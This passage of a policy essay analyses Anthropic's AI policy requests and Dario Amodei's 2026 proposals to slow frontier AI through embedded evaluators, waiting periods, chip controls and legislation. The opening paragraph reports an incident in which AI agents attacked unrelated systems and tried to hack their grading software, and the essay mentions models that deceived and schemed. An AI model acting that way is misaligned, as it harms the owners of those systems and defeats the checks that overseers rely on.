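The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the software that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the incident made Amodei fear that a more capable swarm might take over the internet, which he thought could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not see it as OpenAI's problem alone, because milder incidents had happened across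 the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei could fairly say that this was the kind of concrete evidence he had asked for in January. But it doesn't resolve his main objection then, because an accident at an American company gives China no obvious reason to slow down.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He had always wondered what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he expected a lot from an extra year or two.

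This explains well why extra time is worth more in 2026 than in 2023, but not what changed since January, when he had already described models that deceived, schemed and cheated. Researchers had plenty to study by then, and his objection was about politics.

### Three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, for example from METR, would work inside each company with about as much access as an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of its competitors.
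- **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help with the legal obstacles.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Evaluators come first because a company is unlikely to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Companies would keep training models, but would take the time to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it.

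Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised to bring in evaluators on the same terms. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

Governments were much less keen. Two days after the essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He then called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided. Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI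 slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Amodei had said explicitly that he was not proposing a halt.

Trump's actions were milder than his words. By the end of September he had signed the voluntary safety accord with six companies, and his administration had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither measure slows AI development.

### Five principles for a law

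On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an early outline of a law based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from taking over the development of AI completely.
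5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thought that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with the federal one should not protect a company from lawsuits.

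The speed limit is the most original of the five. Companies have used AI for years in small ways to build more AI, for example to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next, with no person involved or even understanding what was happening. Amodei thought AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon. He proposed a waiting period rather than sorting the activities in between into safe and unsafe. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

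On the fifth principle, Amodei disagrees with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group would limit how much compute companies spend on AI research. Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety.

Anthropic has also started to slow itself down a little. It adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks, while its other research continued.

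### How much time a wait would buy

A 75-day wait delays progress by much less than 75 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *r* times as fast as the old one. The time lost is then:

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/*r*)

A 75-day wait sets research back 12.5 days if the new model would make research 20 percent faster, and 37.5 days if it would double the speed. This is a good feature of the rule, because it has little effect while AI is only slightly useful for research and a much larger effect if progress starts to accelerate sharply.

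Lifland estimated the total effect with a more detailed model. He assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. This wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout, those delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are all medians with wide uncertainty.

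None of these delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. An agency could lengthen the wait, and a rule based on capability could in principle hold a model back until it was safe enough for its capabilities. But somebody would have to decide when it was, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid disputes about that decision.

### More power and a wider lead

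Anthropic's request for 50 gigawatts of new power conflicts with pacing as long as developers use most of their compute for research, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, because more power for compute then means faster progress. A limit on research compute would largely remove the conflict, because companies could use the new data centers to serve customers. Amodei's preferred rule would not steer compute toward customers. There is still a case for building in the United States, because American evaluators and agencies can inspect a data center in Texas far more easily than one in the Persian Gulf.

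The request for a wider lead over China is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. In December 2025, Anthropic's witness Chhabra (2025) urged a Senate committee to protect that lead through chip controls. Amodei argued in September that controls leave room to slow down. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his belief that his measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In November he again wanted the United States to maintain its export controls, and he backed three bills to do so.

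Whether the United States would keep its lead depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If the "several months" that Anthropic estimated in May means six, a 60-to-90-day wait would use up two to five months of the lead, leaving as little as one month. A year-long slowdown would use up all of it.

Better controls would help, but slowly. Suppose American models are six months of normal progress ahead, and that from January 2027 controls cut China's pace to half of America's. The gap would grow by half a month every month and reach 18 months in January 2029. But Amodei feared a dangerous swarm by September 2027, when the gap would be only ten months. If American companies also halved their pace from January 2027, the gap would not grow. The United States could slow down and still extend its lead only if it slowed China more.

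This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese companies that copy American models and methods would slow down when American companies did. Amodei's answer therefore works for a delay of a few months, and might work for a year if the controls were strict and had time to take effect. A two-year slowdown would use up the whole 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for.

Amodei would need China's cooperation for a longer slowdown, and asking for a wider lead makes that cooperation harder to get. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to reach a mutual deal. Export controls might also be useful in bargaining, but only if Washington were willing to relax them in return, and Amodei wants to keep them.

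Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. He also sees a contradiction in the September essay. If AI could escape human control, it is strange to assume that the United States would still control the AI that gave it the lead. Amodei could reply that a lead gives him time to prevent that loss of control, but this works only if American companies use the time for safety.

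### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the AI industry shape its own regulation. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by Anthropic have no such power.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work for the company they were checking, and that evaluators paid the full amount would probably depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay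 Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

Some of this was unfair to the September essay, in which Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and it applies even less to the November essay, with its licensed testers and defense of lawsuits. Karpf's point about pay still stands, because evaluators whom a company is legally required to admit could still be swayed by a job offer at five times their salary.

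Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would leave the decision to a citizens' assembly that reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of AI companies and national governments. This would deal with the conflict of interest, but an assembly without government backing would have even less power over a company than the evaluators Karpf criticizes.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry had shaped regulation to its own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation has some merit, since Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' "commercial advantage", and a speed limit for everyone tends to preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic is at or near the top. But a waiting period hurts the company with the best new model most. A company trying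 to protect its lead would more likely ask for expensive paperwork that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

In a related complaint, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, even if each of them thinks it wise. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

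Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). A law like the one Amodei outlined in November would avoid much of the antitrust problem. If Congress sets the waiting period, companies can obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves.

### Those who want much more

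On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

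Amodei replied to this kind of criticism twelve days later, without mentioning the statement. He defended a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits cite it as their reason for joining, and rivals copy it to compete for staff. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the field. He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy, and said the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

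Mowshowitz is not persuaded, because he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. Rivals that copy them also join the race to build more capable AI, which he thinks is a bad trade. In January he wanted much stronger action than Amodei did, even though he put the chance of powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10 percent.

The main disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland and his colleagues think making the risks that small would take many years, far more time than any lead over China could provide. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China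 seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", since an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. With a lead of only several months, the United States would have to notice quickly if the talks were failing. But if Lifland is right about the years of work required, Amodei's plan would use up the American lead and still leave most of that work undone.

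## Whether the requests need the date to be right

Anthropic and Amodei gave the rapid approach of powerful AI as a reason to act quickly, both on the six groups of requests in March 2025 and on pacing in 2026. If powerful AI turns out to be far off, a request may:

- fail, because it achieves nothing or does more harm than good;
- be worth less, because some of the money or effort goes to waste;
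- be worth about the same, because there were good reasons for it anyway.

A request is date-dependent if it fails or loses a large part of its value.

The size of the error also matters, so the table uses three arrival dates. Early 2027 comes from Anthropic's web announcement, and 2030 is used because the company had called powerful AI almost certain by then. The mid-2030s are close to Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top experts at practically any remote work. Each rating is a judgment of how much good the request would do if the government had granted it in 2025 or, for pacing, at the start of 2027.

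| Request | Early 2027 | 2030 | Mid-2030s | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | High | High | Fairly high | Models can be dangerous before they amount to powerful AI, and testers keep their skills when their tests go out of date. |
| Chip controls | High | High | Low or harmful | Chinese factories make few good AI chips now but could make many by the mid-2030s. |
| Laboratory security | High | High | High | Leading models are already worth stealing. |
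| 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Low | High | Moderate | Most of the power would come too late for an arrival in early 2027, and its later value depends on how widely AI agents spread. |
| Government adoption | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Agencies can get through paperwork faster with models they can already buy. |
| Economic monitoring | Moderate | High | High | Statisticians need figures from before a change in order to measure it. |
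| Pacing by a waiting period | High | High | Low, but cheap | A wait causes little delay while AI adds little to research. |

None of the requests fails if powerful AI arrives in 2030. If it arrives in the mid-2030s, only the chip controls might do more harm than good. The 2027 deadline for new electric power makes little sense even if the forecast is right.

An early arrival would also leave little time for other slow measures. Even a testing office begun in March 2025 would barely have been ready. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if powerful AI is near, it is too late to change who makes the chips, and if it is far off, a country will do better by getting more benefit out of AI than by controlling production. After other users objected, the author conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter.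 That seems right, because a factory takes years to build, while a sales ban reduces China's supply immediately.

### Security, adoption and surveys

Of Anthropic's requests, the one for laboratory security depends least on the date being right. Anthropic said thieves would want its models because they were worth billions of dollars and embodied computing power that export controls had denied to certain countries. Both reasons were true in 2025. Theft has become more dangerous since then, because anyone who copied Mythos Preview would have a model that can find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities.

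The case for government adoption doesn't depend on powerful AI either. Tax processing and clearing Social Security backlogs are largely document work, which 2025 models could already speed up. Agencies that had already fixed their procurement rules would have shorter queues even if powerful AI came late, and could start using it sooner if it came early.

Economic monitoring is more useful if powerful AI takes a few years to arrive. Anthropic wanted new questions in the Annual Business Survey, which could have run at most twice between the submission and early 2027. An arrival in 2030 would allow about five rounds, enough to show what normal change looks like. There may also be more time for surveys than the forecast implies, because Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that many of the technology's effects on society might come a few years after it.

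Anthropic's submission also forecast that 2025 would "likely mark the beginning" of more visible, large-scale economic effects from AI. In January 2026, Amodei did not think that AI's productivity was yet responsible for much of US economic growth. He attributed the growth from data center construction to investors' expectations about the future. So the large effect that had appeared came from building AI, and surveys of how businesses use AI would help to separate this from the effect of using it.

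### Chip controls and the timeline

Analysts disagree about the chip controls partly because they disagree about the timeline. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early 2025 brief from a law and economics research group, treats the timeline as the most important factor. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, controls limit how much AI China can run, even if Chinese companies copy the best models. If it takes ten years or more, the controls may backfire.

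ICLE did not choose between the two. It quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who adds a few years to the dates that chief executives give because executives have different incentives. His estimate is therefore 2030 or a little later, when Chinese factories will probably still be well behind. An official who distrusted Amodei's date could add a few years to it and still support the controls.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued for selling more chips. It treated the tightest controls as sensible only if superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at all mental tasks) was close, and judged that progress had "hit a wall". Within months Mythos Preview had alarmed the banks, and in October AI proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991.

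The condition is also too strict. A government would want to keep a very good hacking tool from a rival whether or not the tool was superintelligent. Brookings made a better argument by citing GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely on Chinese chips and which was about as good at programming as its American competitors. If Chinese chips are already good enough for that, the controls might lose much of their effect well before the mid-2030s.

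Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman considered more than timing in a *Foreign Affairs* essay reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the government introduced the controls. He and Feldman asked whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

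Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. They think controls on American chips become essentially useless if copying is easy because China has good chips of its own, but can still delay China somewhat if copying is easy because of theft or distillation. The controls could therefore fail even if powerful AI arrives when Anthropic forecast, and they could be useful for years after a missed forecast if China still lacked chips.

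They also looked for policies that would be worthwhile in most of the eight worlds, and named energy, basic research, talent and the management of AI's risks. This list supports Anthropic's requests for power and testing, but not the 2027 deadline.

### How likely powerful AI has to be

Anthropic ended its submission by asking officials to take seriously "the possibility of rapid technological development". A possibility can be reason enough to act, depending on how much money and effort the action takes and how much of that would be wasted if the rapid development didn't happen.

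Suppose a request costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* if powerful AI arrives early. If it arrives late, a share *s* of the cost still buys something of lasting value. With an early arrival the country gains *B* − *C*, and with a late one it loses (1 − *s*)*C*. If *p* is the probability of an early arrival, the request is worth making when:

p(B − C) > (1 − p)(1 − s)C

Solving for *p* gives:

p > (1 − s)C ÷ (B − sC)

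With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 30, *p* must exceed 33 percent if nothing of value would last. If 70 percent of the cost would buy something lasting, *p* must exceed only about 13 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *B* for any of Anthropic's requests.

A forecaster who put the chance at 15 percent, which is enough to justify the submission's "could", would support the request that has lasting value and reject the one that doesn't. Someone who believed the web announcement's "expect" would put the chance above 50 percent and support both. The difference between the two words would therefore change some decisions but not others.

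Greenblatt, who puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6 percent, would reject both requests if only an arrival by then counted as early. But most measures can still help if it arrives later. Chip controls, for example, help if powerful AI arrives at any time before Chinese factories catch up.

**Test teams.** A fully equipped testing office would cost about $168 million over two years. If it had a 10 percent chance of preventing a $10 billion loss, its expected benefit would be $1 billion. If half of the cost bought lasting skills, the office would be worth building when the chance of an early arrival was above about 9 percent. With no lasting value, that threshold would rise to 17 percent. The office would also have been useful in the spring of 2026, when there was a dangerous model but arguably no powerful AI. If that use alone repaid the cost, *s*, the share of the cost recovered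 without an early arrival, would be at least 1, and the office would have been worth building however small the chance of an early arrival.

Other policies also depend on the office. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's proposal, a company could release its model if government testers missed their deadline. A law requiring tests would therefore be weak if the office had too few staff to finish them on time.

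**Power plants.** Plants and transmission lines last for decades, and other customers can use them, so *s* should be high. But *B* is low if "early" means by March 2027, because most of the new power would come later. With a cost of 10, a benefit of 12 and 90 percent lasting value, the threshold is 33 percent, the same as for the first request with no lasting value. If an arrival in 2030 counts as early and the benefit is 30, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. Anthropic would have had a much stronger case for the same 50 gigawatts with a later deadline.

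For chip controls, *s* may be negative, because a late arrival could cause harm beyond the original cost. If that harm equals the cost, *s* is −1, and with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 30 the threshold rises to 50 percent. With the hypothetical crossover in 2033, someone who shared Greenblatt's median would put the probability of powerful AI by then a little below 50 percent, and anyone who thought it more likely than not by 2030 would put it above 50 percent.

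### Growing harm and lost credibility

Harm from chip controls would build up gradually, so a single number for the late harm is too simple. The technology policy institute ITIF (2025) gives Huawei's Ascend 910 chip as an example. A Taiwanese company made the chip in 2019. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there. ITIF also argues that American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for their next generation of products, so lost revenue in one year can mean a weaker chip several years later.

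A government can review the controls as it learns more, and ICLE recommends flexible rules, clear measures of success and regular reassessment. One obvious measure is Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's, which Anthropic's source put at 4 percent for 2026. If it rose to 30 percent, the case for a ban would be much weaker. But the Chinese factories would still be there after officials lifted the ban. ICLE warns that once China can make its own leading chips, it may be impossible to restore its dependence on Taiwan.

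The formula also leaves out the damage a missed forecast could do to Anthropic's credibility. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, officials may pay less attention to the company's next warning, even if that danger is real and close. Counting this damage as a loss of 5 in the late case raises the threshold in the earlier example with 70 percent lasting value from 13 to 29 percent.

Amodei wrote that during the wave of concern about AI in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became prominent and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He said a backlash followed, and that by 2025 many political decisions were about AI's opportunities instead of its risks. He was criticizing other people, but a company that announces a date and misses it could add to the same backlash.

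Anthropic could have avoided most of this risk to its credibility, which comes from the stated date. It could have argued for a testing office without giving any date for powerful AI. Chip controls did require some claim about timing, but saying that powerful AI would probably arrive before China could make enough good chips would have supported them almost as well as a six-month window, and would have been much less likely to be wrong.

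### What Anthropic gains and what it pays

If most of the requests make sense without the date, a skeptic may suspect that Anthropic wanted policies that would help its business and added the date and the talk of a "country of geniuses" to make them sound urgent.

| Request | What Anthropic gains | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | Officials also test its rivals, and customers may trust tested models more | Little in 2025; under its 2026 proposals, compliance costs and the risk of a blocked release |
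| Chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors, and perhaps more chips for American buyers | Few lost sales, but quarrels with Nvidia and the White House |
| Laboratory security | Intelligence about attackers and faster security clearances | The cost of meeting stricter standards |
| 50 gigawatts | Faster access to electricity | Nothing in 2025; since February 2026, a pledge to cover grid upgrades and price increases |
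| Government adoption | Federal customers | Nothing |
| Economic monitoring | Better data for its own planning | The risk that the data will support new taxes on AI companies |
| Pacing | Its rivals slow down too | Delays to its own models |

The request for government adoption of AI fits the suspicion best, because Anthropic was asking the government to buy more of what Anthropic sells, at no cost to the company, and the argument for this barely depends on when powerful AI arrives. Economic monitoring is the request that fits least. Figures showing that AI was destroying jobs would strengthen the case for taxing the companies responsible, and in June 2026 Amodei suggested that such taxes might one day pay for a universal basic income.

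Anthropic also found that export controls could hurt its own business. In 2025 it had asked for restrictions on exporting "certain model weights". According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the US government later required a license before Anthropic could transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including those working legally in the United States. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off the affected models for everyone.

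The government reversed its ban on Fable 5, but Lawfare, which covers national security law, expects the trust lost abroad to be hard to rebuild. A Japanese developer soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* places the episode in a long history of officials trying to avoid controlling too little or too much. The ban on nearly all foreign use went far beyond what Anthropic had asked for, which was to protect a few files from adversaries. Still, a company thinking only of its profits would have done better not to invite controls on its own product.

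Its proposals for regulation have brought a different complaint. In October 2026 David Sacks argued that the company's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, because it treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A threshold based on compute alone would do that in time, because companies can afford more compute every year. Anthropic had guarded against this in June by proposing that the rules apply only to developers with large revenues or research budgets. A bill without such a limit would support Sacks's suspicion.

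Pacing looks like the most costly request, but it has cost little so far. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait and delayed training run. They reached $98.85, after falling below their initial public offering price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the news evidently didn't frighten investors.

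Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter. Häggström is right that this is tiny compared with the danger Amodei describes. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days is a better test of sincerity, because a leading company would lose much more by it.

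Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own near-term interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes limit its choices in ways outsiders can't easily see. That seems a fair description of the table too, which includes sacrifice, self-interest and cases where the two are hard to tell apart.

The forecast may deserve more suspicion than the requests. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares. A market of that size is worth much more to an investor if the technology is two years away than if it is ten. Quartz likewise read *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a positioning statement. These incentives are a good reason to rely on outside tests of capability instead of Amodei's sense of the pace inside his company, though they don't make the forecast false.

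Some of the requests depend on the forecast date. Amodei uses it as a premise in his argument for chip controls, and Anthropic based the deadline for its energy target on the same year. But Anthropic's case for laboratory security and government adoption would be just as strong without the date.

### Why the 2025 requests were modest

The opposite suspicion is that Anthropic asked for too little to have believed its forecast. A company that expected powerful AI within two years might have asked for compulsory tests, government power to block dangerous models and a plan for mass unemployment. Anthropic instead asked for voluntary agreements and new questions in census surveys. By June 2026 Amodei was suggesting insurance for workers forced into lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor.

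In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained the change. The earlier measures were "not enough", he wrote, but they "have felt like all that was possible". He gave two reasons. Policymakers who looked only at what AI could already do saw an ordinary technology and preferred to leave it alone. Nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so good rules were hard to write even for those who wanted them.

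Uncertainty about the dangers is a serious problem for early regulation. Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He had seen this with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. He wrote that when the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, 95 percent of its compliance work could easily go to items that mattered little, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Laws are much harder to change than a company's own policy.

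This explains why Anthropic did not propose detailed safety rules in 2025, but not why its submission named no budget for the testing office, or why the company did not ask for a standby law letting the government block a model that tests had shown to be dangerous. Anthropic could have done both without predicting which danger would come first. A standby law would have taken time to pass, which was a reason to start early.

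Good evidence supports the political explanation. In January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even Anthropic's seemingly common-sense proposals. Anthropic was bolder where lawmakers were more willing. In the submission it asked the administration to "encourage" companies to share information about their safety testing, but in 2025 it supported laws in California and New York that require large developers to disclose such information.

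But the submission was ambitious in places. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power and AI tools throughout the federal government, which the administration already supported and which would benefit the company. The submission was more cautious about government measures that might have bound Anthropic. Political realism and self-interest could each explain this pattern, and the submission alone can't show which mattered more.

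Another, simpler explanation, which Amodei didn't give, is that modest requests suit an uncertain forecast. Suppose again that a measure is worth 30 if powerful AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late. Surveys that cost 1 are then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 3 percent, while a slowdown that costs 25 needs a chance above 83 percent. Someone who put the odds at 50 percent, as Amodei did in February 2026 for the next one to three years, should want the surveys but not the slowdown.

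The answer changes if the benefit is much larger. If the slowdown would prevent a disaster that would cause a loss of 500, it needs a chance of only 5 percent to be worthwhile. This is how Mowshowitz could think powerful AI unlikely by the end of 2027 and still want much stronger action than Amodei did. Lifland expects safety research to take far longer than Amodei does, which makes an early start more valuable whenever powerful AI arrives. Much of the disagreement over how much to ask for is about the size of the danger and the work needed to reduce it.

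Anthropic's modest requests are therefore poor evidence that it doubted its forecast. A better criticism is that it didn't tell officials how inadequate it thought the requested measures were. The submission did advise the government to be ready for "ambitious policy responses", but an official could easily have read the list of requests as everything the company thought the situation required. Anthropic used only ten of the fifteen pages it was allowed, so it had room to say which further measures it would want if its forecast began to come true.
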